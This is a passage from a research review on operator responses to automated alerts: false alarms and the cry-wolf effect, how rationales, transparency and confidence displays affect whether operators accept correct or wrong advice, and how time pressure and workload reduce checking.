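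Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the jump in accuracy, though slower responses may have given pilots longer to see where an aircraft was going. They concluded that a low threshold can be worthwhile, but warned against extending this conclusion to more extreme settings. The PPV of their false-alarm-prone alert was still 70%, far above the tank detector's 9%.

### When it pays to ignore an alert

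Ignoring alerts can be a sensible policy. The designer's threshold rule also applies to the operator. If she has nothing to go on except the alert, she should respond when

PPV > cost of a needless response / (cost of a needless response + cost of ignoring a true alert)

At the tank detector's PPV of 9%, responding is worthwhile if ignoring a true alert is more than about ten times as bad as responding to a false one.

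A glance at the nitrogen display takes only a few seconds and a missed fault could make the tank implode, so the operator should look every time. Switching to the backup supply takes much more work, because she then has to regulate the pump. At a PPV of 9%, she should usually switch only if the display confirms the fault. A low PPV is therefore a reason to check before acting. Ignoring the alert makes sense only when even the check would be too disruptive, which can happen when she is in the middle of something important, as the busy pilots in the eye-tracking study were.

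For a given PPV and given costs, the rule tells the operator to answer either every alert or none. People often do something in between. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, apparently from Bliss and Dunn (2000), in which people did a demanding hand-eye task while responding to alarms of varying reliability. Most matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, a pattern known as probability matching. A few answered every alarm, and one answered none. In earlier work, about 10% of participants had used one of these all-or-none strategies, saying it was the best way to keep their attention on the main task.

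Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose 60% of alerts are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. An operator who answers every alert is right 60% of the time, but one who answers a random 60% is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With the tank detector, an operator who answered a random 9% of alerts would leave about nine of the ten real failures unanswered. Matching does less harm if the operator has another way to identify true alerts, such as checking the pressure trend. A test should therefore record which alerts people leave unanswered as well as how many.

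### Discounting, distrust and worn-down attention

Suppose an operator in a simulator fails to act on a true alert after a week of false ones. She may have noticed it and rationally discounted it, judging that it was probably false and not worth interrupting her work for. She may have lost trust in the system and now give its alerts less weight than their PPV justifies. Or the number of alerts may have worn down her attention, so that she barely noticed this one. The simulator log looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An operator who discounts alerts rationally needs a better PPV or an easier way to check them. One who has lost trust may need evidence of how often the system is right, and one whose attention has worn down needs fewer alerts, even if the PPV stays the same.

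Trust questionnaires won't distinguish these cases. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed research in which people reported high trust in a system but chose to work manually, or reported low trust but used it anyway, particularly under high workload. They recommend studying compliance and reliance as behaviour, without assuming that trust causes them.

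Experimenters can learn more by varying one property of the system at a time and recording what people look at. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Measurement | Rational discounting | Lost trust | Worn-down attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the PPV, with the same number of alerts per hour | Fewer responses if the PPV falls below the level at which responding pays | Fewer responses, even while responding still pays | Little change |
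| Raise the number of alerts per hour, with the same PPV | Little change unless checking becomes more costly | Little change at first | Fewer and slower responses |
| Raise the cost of ignoring a true alert | More responses | Some increase, but still too few | Little change |
| Eye movements and memory of the alert | Operator notices the alert and can say why she left it | Operator notices the alert and also checks the instruments during silence | Operator looks late or not at all, and may not remember the alert |
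| Improve the detector halfway through | Recovery once she learns the new PPV | Slow recovery | Recovery if the number of alerts falls |

The explanations can also operate together, and real behaviour will rarely fit one column, but the table helps explain the experiments above. Three false alarms delayed the pilots' first look by more than 11 seconds, and three is too few to wear anyone's attention down. The delay appeared when the pilots were busy and almost vanished when they weren't, which fits a judgement about whether looking was worth the time it took from other tasks. Rational discounting explains less in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, where students ignored a green cue that was right nine times out of ten. That result fits better with distrust spreading from the red cue to the green one.

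### Radar records from air traffic control

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 rule-based conflict alerts at US en-route centres to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, and how long the change took. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

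False alarms did not appear to make controllers slow or unresponsive. Centres with more false alarms did not have longer response times or more unanswered true alerts. They did have more unanswered alerts overall, but there was no sign that these were true alerts. A conference paper from the same project, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), counted 497 alerts at five facilities and classed 47% of them as false. It also found no link between false alerts and loss of separation between aircraft. The team concluded that the alert algorithm needed no substantial change.

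Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so they usually knew about the situation and could judge it from the same display. Allendoerfer and colleagues' voice recordings also suggest this, because controllers had usually spoken to the aircraft before any alert they answered. A student who hears a spoken alert about a gauge she has not been watching has much less information for judging it.

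The rule for responding also leads us to expect no cry-wolf effect here. With 45% false alerts, the PPV is 55%, and even at the worst centre it was 42%. At 42%, responding is worthwhile if ignoring a true alert is more than about 1.4 times as bad as responding needlessly. Ignoring a possible collision is far worse than that, so rational controllers at any of these centres should have answered every alert they could not dismiss by looking at the traffic. The absence of a cry-wolf effect is therefore consistent with rational discounting, and it counts more heavily against the idea that false alarms reliably destroy trust.

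The study can't show what would happen at a much lower PPV, because none of the centres had false alerts as common as those in the West African system, where 99.4% of the conflict alerts that controllers reviewed were false. Diack and colleagues warn that if those alerts share a sound with other alarms, controllers may come to ignore the other alarms too. With only five facilities in the study, differences in traffic or staffing could also have hidden a modest effect. Radar tracks show what aircraft did but not whether or when a controller noticed an alert.

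The finding is also limited because controllers had often acted before the alert. The sample therefore contains few conflicts they had not seen coming, which are the ones where an alert matters most. One result is relevant to these conflicts. When the geometry of a conflict was hard to picture, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts. They seem to have waited for an alert where their own judgement was weakest, and then hesitated to act on it. The team suggested changing the system to help with conflicts that are hard to picture.

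### How a hospital ward differs

In the same paper, Wickens and colleagues accept that false alarms do cause cry-wolf behaviour in health care and system monitoring. This is plausible for nurses because a controller can check a conflict alert on the screen in front of her, while a nurse may hear an alarm from another room and have to leave the patient she is treating to check it.

The PPV can also be much lower. Tuttle and colleagues counted the sepsis model's alerts hour by hour and found 24 false alerts for every true one, so responding is worthwhile only if ignoring a true alert is at least 24 times as bad as making a needless visit. That may well be the case for sepsis, but if the nurse has several patients, each visit also delays care for another patient.

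If nurses on a ward take longer to answer an alarm after two hours with many non-actionable ones, meaning alarms that called for no treatment, they may have learned to discount the alarms. Alternatively, those two hours may have brought sicker patients and more alarms of every kind, leaving less time to answer each one. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare hours in which the same nurse had similar work but different numbers of non-actionable alarms. It would also help to record whether she could see the patient or the monitor from where she stood. A nurse who glances at the screen and stays where she is has responded, but a log of room entries would count her as ignoring the alarm.

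### Experiments with drivers

Recent driving experiments have had conflicting results. Weibull and colleagues put 80 drivers in a simulator and gave each of them three scripted alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching. One of the alerts was false. It came first for half of the drivers and second for the other half, so the third alert was always true. They measured how long each driver held up the ambulance or police car.

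Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the vehicle by an average of 1.6 seconds. Those who had a false alert first delayed it by 8.5 seconds at their first true one. By the third alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. A single false alarm therefore had a large effect when it was a driver's only experience of the system, but the effect faded after one true alert. That looks more like drivers updating a rough estimate of the PPV than lasting distrust. But by the third alert the drivers had also had practice at moving over, and three alerts in half an hour are weak evidence about months of use.

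Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found a less forgiving response. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched short dashcam videos, each containing a hazard, and indicated which side it was on. Each driver watched 100 videos without warnings and another 100 in which beeps accompanied 80 of the hazards. The beeps came between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after. They made responses faster at every timing, even though 20 of the 100 hazards had none. Accuracy stayed above 90%.

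In the second experiment, with 48 other drivers, only half of the videos contained a hazard, and some beeps were false alarms. The beeps had a PPV of 80% for one group and 50% for the other. They no longer helped either group detect hazards faster or more accurately, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Drivers tolerated misses and bad timing, but they seem to have stopped using the warning once it included false alarms, even when 80% of the warnings were true.

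The two experiments differed in more than false alarms. Every video in the first contained a hazard, but only half did in the second, so drivers also had to decide whether there was one. They had nothing to do but watch the road and were right about 93% of the time, which left little room for a warning to help. Like the air traffic controllers, they could check every alert by looking. A distracted driver might have gained more from the same beeps.

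The earlier simulator studies that Song and Wolfe review had equally mixed results. Some found that false alarms lowered compliance, while others found that drivers braked sooner with a warning than without one, even when more than 20% of warnings were false. In one experiment, drivers who had learned to ignore an oversensitive system coped better when it missed a real danger. Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms in a session may matter as well as the proportion. Their own participants experienced at least 20 false alarms, compared with eight or fewer in several studies where drivers kept complying.

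They also cite evidence that drivers mind a needless warning less if they can see a reason for it. A warning about a car that brakes and then speeds up again reduces compliance less than a warning about an empty road. Similarly, a false alert about the methanol tank may damage the system's credibility less if it follows a visible dip in pressure than if it sounds while every reading is steady. An experimenter who uses only false alarms with no apparent cause could therefore overstate the harm from a real system's mistakes.

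## How missing, unclear and wrong rationales lead to operator errors

A rationale explains an alert to the operator, which may help her tell true alerts from false ones. But a vague rationale can lead her to reject good advice, and a convincing one can lead her to accept bad advice. Most experiments on rationales use an aid that recommends an action instead of only raising an alert. The experimenters count how often people accept its advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

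### The same alert with different rationales

Suppose the alert on the methanol tank sounds and the system recommends switching to the backup nitrogen supply. If it gives no rationale, the operator has to find the evidence herself or judge the advice by the system's record. If she has time, she checks the nitrogen display and loses little from the missing rationale. If she is busy, she will probably respond as she usually does to this system's alerts, rejecting correct advice if the last few alerts were false and accepting wrong advice if they were true.

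An unclear rationale might read "anomaly score 0.86, driven by variables 4, 9 and 11". This may be accurate, but the operator can't compare it with anything on her panel until she has looked up the variables. That takes time, and she may treat the rationale as evidence of whatever fault she already suspects.

Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, watched three experienced press-line operators at a car manufacturer handle alerts from an AI aid trained on a month of sensor data from a hydraulic press. One interface showed only warnings and standard error codes, while the other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended repair. With the first interface, the operators worked harder to make sense of the warnings, and they sometimes trusted the system and sometimes hesitated to follow it. Three people are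 too few to establish an effect, and Apak did not test the patterns statistically, but the mixed reactions suggest that a missing rationale can cause both misuse and disuse.

A sound rationale might read "nitrogen flow low although the primary supply valve is set to open, so the valve has probably failed". The operator can confirm this with two readings, but she may skip the check because the rationale reads as if someone had already done it.

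A wrong rationale can do harm even when the alert is true. If the rationale names a pump when the fault is in a valve, an operator may check the pump, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the alert itself was false.

When an alert is false, its rationale can reveal the mistake or hide it. If transmitter 2 has stuck and caused a false alert, "Pressure low on transmitter 2" accurately gives the reason for the alert, and an operator who compares the reading with transmitter 1 will find the error. "Primary supply valve probably failed" doesn't tell her which reading to check, and it sounds more like a diagnosis.

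### Three levels of transparency

Researchers often use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory to describe what a rationale contains. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted it from a theory that divides situation awareness into three levels. The model sorts what a display reveals about an automated system into three matching levels. The first level covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. The third covers the results it expects and how uncertain they are.

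The tank alert could look like this at each level, with invented figures:

| Level | What it adds | The alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and proposed action | "Tank pressure falling. Goal: keep air out of the tank. Proposed action: switch to backup nitrogen." |
| 2 | Reasoning | "Nitrogen flow has dropped by 70% although the primary valve is set to open. Pump speed has not changed. Probable cause: failed primary valve." |
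| 3 | Projected results | "Without action, pressure reaches the safety limit in 6 minutes. With backup nitrogen and a slower pump, it recovers in about 4. Chance that the diagnosis is right: 80%." |

Each level gives the operator something different to check. She can compare the goal with what she knows about the shift, for example that a technician is lowering the pressure on purpose. She can compare the reasoning with her instruments. The projection is harder to check, because she may have to wait to see whether it comes true.

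An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent situation the proposed action and its projected result may be enough. They expect extra information to add to the operator's workload because she has to read it, although a projection can save her some calculation.

They do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case. If a display shows that a system is unreliable, users should trust the system less. Higher trust ratings are therefore evidence of a better rationale only if the system deserves the trust.

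### Scoring right and wrong advice

Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory to score how an operator responds to advice. Accepting correct advice is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. These terms describe the operator's decisions, not the detector's. The operator's d′ measures how well they distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, and a negative criterion (c) means they lean towards accepting advice.

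If the aid is right on a share r of occasions, and the operator accepts a share H of its right advice and a share F of its wrong advice, her overall accuracy is

accuracy = rH + (1 − r)(1 − F)

This assumes that there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right one.

Suppose an aid is right 75% of the time, and operators who see no rationale accept 90% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Rationale A only raises acceptance of right advice, to 96%, while rationale B only lowers acceptance of wrong advice, to 23.5%.

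| | No rationale | Rationale A | Rationale B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 40% | 23.5% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.75 | −0.28 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 87% | 86.6% |
| Right advice rejected, per 100 decisions | 7.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Wrong advice accepted, per 100 decisions | 10 | 10 | 5.9 |

Both rationales raise d′ to 2.00, and their overall accuracy is almost the same. But with Rationale A, operators accept just as much wrong advice as before. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting right advice, Rationale A reduces the total harm by about 4% and Rationale B by about 38%. Reports should give the acceptance rates for both right and wrong advice, because d′ or overall accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

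The difference is larger still when most alerts are false. Of about 110 alerts from the tank detector at its lower threshold, 10 are true and 100 are false. At the acceptance rates in the table, operators without a rationale would act on 9 true alerts and 40 false ones. With Rationale A, they would act on 9.6 true alerts and 40 false ones, and with Rationale B, on 9 true alerts and about 24 false ones. In an experiment where the aid is right 75% of the time, the overall accuracy score depends mostly on whether people accept correct advice, so it may be a poor guide to a system with a low PPV.

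Chen and colleagues also list a fifth outcome, in which the operator rejects wrong advice but then takes a different wrong action. For example, she may rightly doubt that the valve has failed but adjust the pump when the real fault is a leak. A simple count of accepted and rejected advice would record this as a success.

### An experiment with 200 missions

Rationale A closely resembles what happened in the experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In it, 131 undergraduates, with an average age of 20, chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect it. Each mission weighted these three capabilities differently, and conditions such as rain could change the vehicles' scores.

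A simulated aid called the Recommender offered its preferred vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. Participants had 25 seconds to choose and learned after each mission whether they and the aid had been right. The aid was right on 75% of missions, and the training described it as only reasonably reliable.

Each participant completed 100 missions with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency display. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the aid gave each capability, which corresponds roughly to level 1. The high-transparency display covered all three levels. It showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each capability, which conditions it had taken into account, how much each condition had changed the score, and the final result.

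When the aid gave wrong advice, it had left out a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. The high-transparency display showed these mistakes. For example, if the aid had left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. In 10% of the missions with right advice, the aid still made a mistake, but one too small to change its choice. Finding an error was therefore not enough reason for participants to reject Plan A.

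| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in rejecting wrong advice. *Correction* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2025) fixes a table in the original paper that had swapped the two acceptance rates for right advice.

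These rates give an overall accuracy of 82.5% with low transparency and 86.5% with high transparency. In 20 practice missions without the aid, participants had averaged about 83%. The low-transparency aid therefore seems to have saved time without making decisions more accurate, although the effect of practice makes this comparison uncertain. High transparency raised accuracy by about four percentage points over low transparency, almost entirely because participants accepted more correct advice.

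Participants also had the information they needed to reject more of the wrong advice. To do that, they had to compare the aid's graph with the map and notice a missing symbol or a wrong number, whereas they could accept Plan A without making the comparison. The shift in c towards agreement suggests that some participants accepted the advice without checking it closely because the display was fuller.

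Tatasciore and colleagues review earlier experiments with similar results. In one, higher transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was more reliable. In another, higher transparency led people to accept more wrong advice. People also tended to agree with the aid in an experiment with time pressure. People may read a rationale critically only when they already expect a mistake.

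The participants were students with a single task, and they received feedback after every mission, which operators rarely get. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies in more realistic simulators have generally found that experts perform better with transparency. Experts may know better where to look for an error, but they also have other work to attend to.

### Explaining the aid in advance

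Operators can also learn how an aid works before they use it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested this in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. In their first experiment, 72 psychology students took part online, steering a simulated ship to avoid another vessel. An aid called Caskade, which used a programmed scoring rule rather than a trained model, recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course.

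Collision regulations usually favor turning right and passing behind the other ship. In an earlier study, students had resisted Caskade's advice to turn left, so Pharmer and colleagues added the regulations to its scoring rule. The new rule gave equal weight to the distance between the ships, the length of the detour and compliance with the regulations. The students in the new study learned before they began that Caskade considered all three. Its advice was right on 28 of the 32 trials that needed a turn.

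Students accepted 82% of the correct advice to turn right and 61% of the correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare the 61% with 48% in the earlier study and credit the new instructions for the increase. The evidence for this is weak because the experiment had no group without the instructions, and the aid's rule and the students' scoring had also changed. The paper's introduction also gives the earlier figure as 63%, perhaps because it counted different trials, and acceptance did not rise from that figure.

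The paper also contradicts itself on safety. According to its discussion of the first experiment, ships passed at safer distances than in the earlier study, but according to the general discussion, there was no difference.

The students could hardly tell correct turn advice from wrong advice. They accepted 72% of the correct recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.1. Accepting everything would have given them the better direction 87.5% of the time, but at these rates they ended up with it only about 67% of the time. The 68% is a rough figure because each student received only four wrong recommendations. Still, the instructions had given these students no practical way to tell which recommendations were wrong.

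### Confidence information

Some aids show how likely their advice is to be right, which in principle helps the operator decide when to check it. For example, a nitrogen diagnosis with 60% confidence should be checked more closely than one with 95%.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in the same experiment by giving 67 of the 131 participants confidence information on every mission. The aid was either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the training explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence. These percentages were accurate. Each label appeared on 50 of every 100 missions, and the aid was right on 45 of the "highly confident" missions and 30 of the "somewhat confident" ones.

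Giving participants this information made no difference to accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or usability, and it did not strengthen the effect of transparency.

The labels still affected their decisions, however. When advice was labelled somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice. When it was labelled highly confident, they accepted 91% and 36%. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong was about the same in both cases (d′ was 1.87 and 1.80), but they were more inclined to accept the highly confident advice (c moved from −0.23 to −0.53).

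A calculation suggests why this produced no visible benefit. A participant with a d′ of 2 who always sets the best possible threshold for accepting advice would be right on 87.3% of missions if she knew only that the aid is right 75% of the time. If she also knew whether the chance on a given mission was 90% or 60%, she would be right on 88.8%. Even perfect use of the labels would have gained her only 1.5 percentage points, unless they also prompted her to check more carefully. Advice with a 60% chance of being right is still more likely right than wrong, so the label alone gave her no reason to reject it.

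Confidence information can help more when low confidence means that the advice is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid for dealing with aircraft icing. Its advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence accepted wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good policy overall but meant they also rejected some advice that was right.

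In their second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues showed half of the 56 students a confidence percentage with each of Caskade's recommendations. Caskade was now right on 24 of the 32 trials that needed a turn, and it was wrong more often on the difficult ones.

| Difficulty | Trials | Confidence shown | Advice that was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 11 | 70–74% | 73% |
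| Difficult | 12 | 65–69% | 59% |

The students who were shown percentages accepted 75.3% of the turn advice, compared with 72.2% for those who were not. In a Bayesian test, the data were about three times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. Passing distances and trust did not differ significantly either.

The displayed percentages may have been too similar to be useful. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's actual reliability ranged from 59% to 100%. A student who saw 66% on one trial and 76% on another had little reason to think that the first recommendation was close to a coin toss and the second was certain to be right. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this display than against confidence information in general.

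Students who saw percentages accepted 61% of the wrong advice, and the others accepted 51%. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 56 students who each received eight wrong recommendations is too small to rule out some harm from the percentages.

Both groups accepted the aid's advice less often on difficult trials (64%) than on easy ones (81%). Pharmer and colleagues had expected the opposite, because people need more help with hard problems. They suggest that students noticed the aid's errors on the difficult trials and lost trust in it, and may also have been overconfident in their own judgement.

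This experiment also shows why it matters what people do after rejecting advice. When students rejected a wrong recommendation, their ship passed about 21 pixels from the other one on average, compared with 56 to 58 pixels when they accepted it. Rejecting wrong advice should have made them safer, so either their own manoeuvres were worse or the "wrong" advice was not the less safe option.

The format of a probability can affect how people understand it. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, while the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. But no format can correct a wrong estimate. If a stuck transmitter falsely shows that nitrogen flow has stopped, the tank model may report a failure with high confidence because the reading looks exactly like one from a real failure.

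### Explanations for spacecraft and air traffic control

Explanations may help most when the system's conclusion is uncertain. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had participants diagnose simulated spacecraft anomalies with an AI agent called Daphne. Each participant completed one session with basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and one with advanced explanations, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. Both sessions included some scenarios in which the diagnosis was fairly certain and some in which it was not.

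Participants did worse on every measure when uncertainty was high, and the advanced explanations improved performance especially in those scenarios. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected their fuller display to help more when the aid was less confident, but it did not.

The tasks may account for the difference. Someone diagnosing an anomaly can use a detailed justification to compare several possible causes, whereas the students had only two plans and could accept the first. Dutta and colleagues also added numbers and justifications at the same time, so it is unclear which part of the advanced explanations helped. The tank operator's task is closer to the spacecraft task, because a fall in pressure could come from a valve, a pump, a leak or a transmitter.

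In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) studied workload and attitudes among 11 professional controllers, most of them now instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The aid proposed new routes for aircraft on conflicting paths. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters possible solutions and keeps mostly the best ones.

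In one condition, controllers saw only the proposed routes and the instructions needed to carry them out. In the other, they saw a heat map of the routes the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. A controller could use this map to see why a right turn was better than a left turn, or how long an aircraft could wait before turning.

Brain recordings indicated slightly lower workload with the heat map, and participants were more willing to use the tool. But the map did not significantly change how much they thought the tool would improve their work. In interviews, the professionals preferred the plain version. They worried the map would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and considered it more useful for training and planning than for live traffic.

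The recordings can't show whether controllers made better decisions. A controller who understands a proposal quickly may have a lower workload, but so may one who has stopped checking proposals. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to include some unsafe proposals and count how many the controllers accepted. Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the algorithm proposed something different. That doubt would help when the algorithm was right but do harm when it was wrong.

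### When the rationale is wrong

Two earlier medical studies tested whether explanations help people catch bad advice. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians saw predictions from AI models, some with heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. The experimenters had deliberately biased some of the models, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients.

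Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps reduced the loss by about two points, but this difference was not statistically significant. They could highlight parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, a clue that the model was wrong, but few clinicians seem to have used it.

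In a 2024 study, Nagendran and colleagues tested whether doctors consult an AI's explanation when its advice looks dangerous. They tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors made prescribing decisions before and after seeing an AI recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe and came with four types of explanation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look noticeably longer at any of the explanations when the advice was unsafe. How useful they said an explanation was had no clear relation to how long they looked at it.

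An explanation can help someone catch an error only if she looks at it and then compares it with other evidence. The intensive-care doctors may not have looked at the explanations. The students with the Recommender accepted more correct advice when they had the fuller display, so they were probably using it, but they seldom made the extra comparisons needed to catch more errors. A tank operator might not read the rationale, or she might read "nitrogen flow low" and never look at the nitrogen display.

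In more recent experiments, Pharmer and colleagues found no sign that a confidence figure helped people catch wrong advice. Dutta and colleagues did find that detailed justifications helped when the diagnosis was uncertain. That benefit may not extend to a confident but false diagnosis, which a stuck transmitter can produce, because it lacks the warning of possible error that comes with an uncertain one.

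The experiments with the Recommender and the biased X-ray models may also understate the danger of a convincing rationale, because their displays gave people at least some chance to see the faulty reasoning. Nothing would look out of place in a rationale that invents a plausible cause, so it could be harder to catch. Measuring that harm requires a test that shows every operator the same wrong alert but gives some no rationale, others an accurate account of the faulty reasoning and the rest a convincing but false account.

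### Rationales written by language models

Language models can easily produce this type of rationale. Researchers have asked different questions about the text itself and about the people who read it.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) found that three language models usually wrote fluent justifications for a simulated power-grid controller's poor choices. The models' instructions were written as if each choice had been correct, which probably encouraged this. The result shows how often such text can be wrong, but no operators read the explanations, so it is unknown how often they would mislead a control-room crew.

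The number of wrong rationales that lead to errors depends on both:

errors per 100 alerts = wrong rationales per 100 alerts × share that operators accept

If a model writes 10 wrong rationales per 100 alerts and operators accept 40% of them, four will lead to an error. Scoring the text can show how many rationales are wrong, but only a test with operators can show how many of the wrong ones they accept. Improving the model may change both numbers. If it writes only five wrong rationales per 100 alerts, but operators come to trust it and accept 80% of them, there will still be four errors.

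In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers to prepare for language-model assistants in nuclear power plants. The assistant they have in mind would answer staff questions about equipment condition and explain a diagnostic model's findings. They point out that a false answer could lead staff to the wrong conclusion about the plant, and that even if staff catch the error, they may trust the assistant less in future.

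As a safeguard, the assistant could check its answers against plant documents and show its confidence in each one, but Yamani and colleagues warn that the extra information could bury important messages. At the time of the review, they were testing whether color-coding answers by confidence changes what people look at, how much they trust the assistant and what they do. They were also extending the work to compare university students with employees of Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre. People who know a plant well may notice answers that contradict their expectations, which students could easily miss.

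## How time pressure, workload, fatigue and crew working change the response

An operator needs time, attention and alertness to check an alert's rationale against the instruments, and may lack any of them when a real alert arrives. People call all three shortages "stress", but they interfere with different parts of handling an alert, so they can lead to different errors.

### What each kind of stress does to checking

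A short deadline mainly limits the operator's ability to check a recommendation. The tank operator can still hear the chime and read "switch to backup nitrogen", but she may not have time to compare the nitrogen flow with the valve position. Agreeing is quicker than working out an alternative, so a short deadline should make her accept more recommendations, both right and wrong.

Competing tasks can interfere before the operator has read anything. In the simulated flights with eye tracking, busy pilots whose aid often gave false alarms were slow to look at the gauges. Operators can easily put off an alert that interrupts other work, so a heavy workload should lead to more late and missing responses. Once an operator does look, she has less attention left for checking. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research in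 which people became complacent about reliable automation, especially when they had several tasks at once.

Fatigue makes lapses of attention more likely, so a tired operator may miss an alert's chime. She may also misjudge how confident she should be. Theory does not clearly predict whether she will accept more advice or less. Accepting advice saves effort, but Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which fatigue lowered people's trust in automation and led them to reject more of its help.

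Fear tends to narrow attention to whatever seems most dangerous. The operator may act on the tank alert without checking it if it concerns that danger, or fail to notice it if it doesn't. Acute stress also reduces working memory, which she needs to compare two readings. But Conklin and colleagues note that moderate stress can improve performance, so the effect probably depends on how frightened she is.

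Time pressure, heavy workload, fatigue and crew working can all reduce checking. An operator who checks less will probably do whatever takes the least effort. The easiest response is to carry on working when a chime interrupts, and to press the button when a screen offers a complete plan and a button to accept it. The same operator could therefore ignore more alerts and accept more recommendations during one difficult shift.

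### Twelve seconds or twenty-five

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested how a deadline affects whether people accept advice. As in the 200-mission experiment, an automated aid advised participants as they chose vehicles for missions. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision, and the aid's display had either low or high transparency.

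With the shorter deadline of 12 seconds, participants used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. They also caught fewer of the aid's errors, which seems to explain at least part of the drop in accuracy. High transparency made their decisions more accurate and raised their ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

Both can be true, as in this invented example. Given 25 seconds, participants are right on 82% of missions with the plain display and 86% with the fuller one. Given 12 seconds, they are right on 78% and 82%. The fuller display raises accuracy by four percentage points under either deadline, and the shorter deadline lowers it by four points with either display.

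Decision times from the 200-mission experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggest why the fuller display, which saved one second, could not make up for a deadline 13 seconds shorter. When students had 25 seconds, correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average. A 12-second limit would have cut short many of the slower ones, probably including those in which a student compared the aid's graph with the map.

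A deadline doesn't always make people less accurate. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search simulated medical images for target letters, either unaided or with a highly reliable aid. They tracked each search by recording mouse movements over the image. Time pressure varied from trial to trial in one experiment and between blocks of trials in the other.

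In both experiments, time pressure made unaided people worse at telling whether a target was present. People with the aid did not get worse, although they searched less of the image. They seem to have followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. But they always did worse than the aid would have alone, with or without time pressure.

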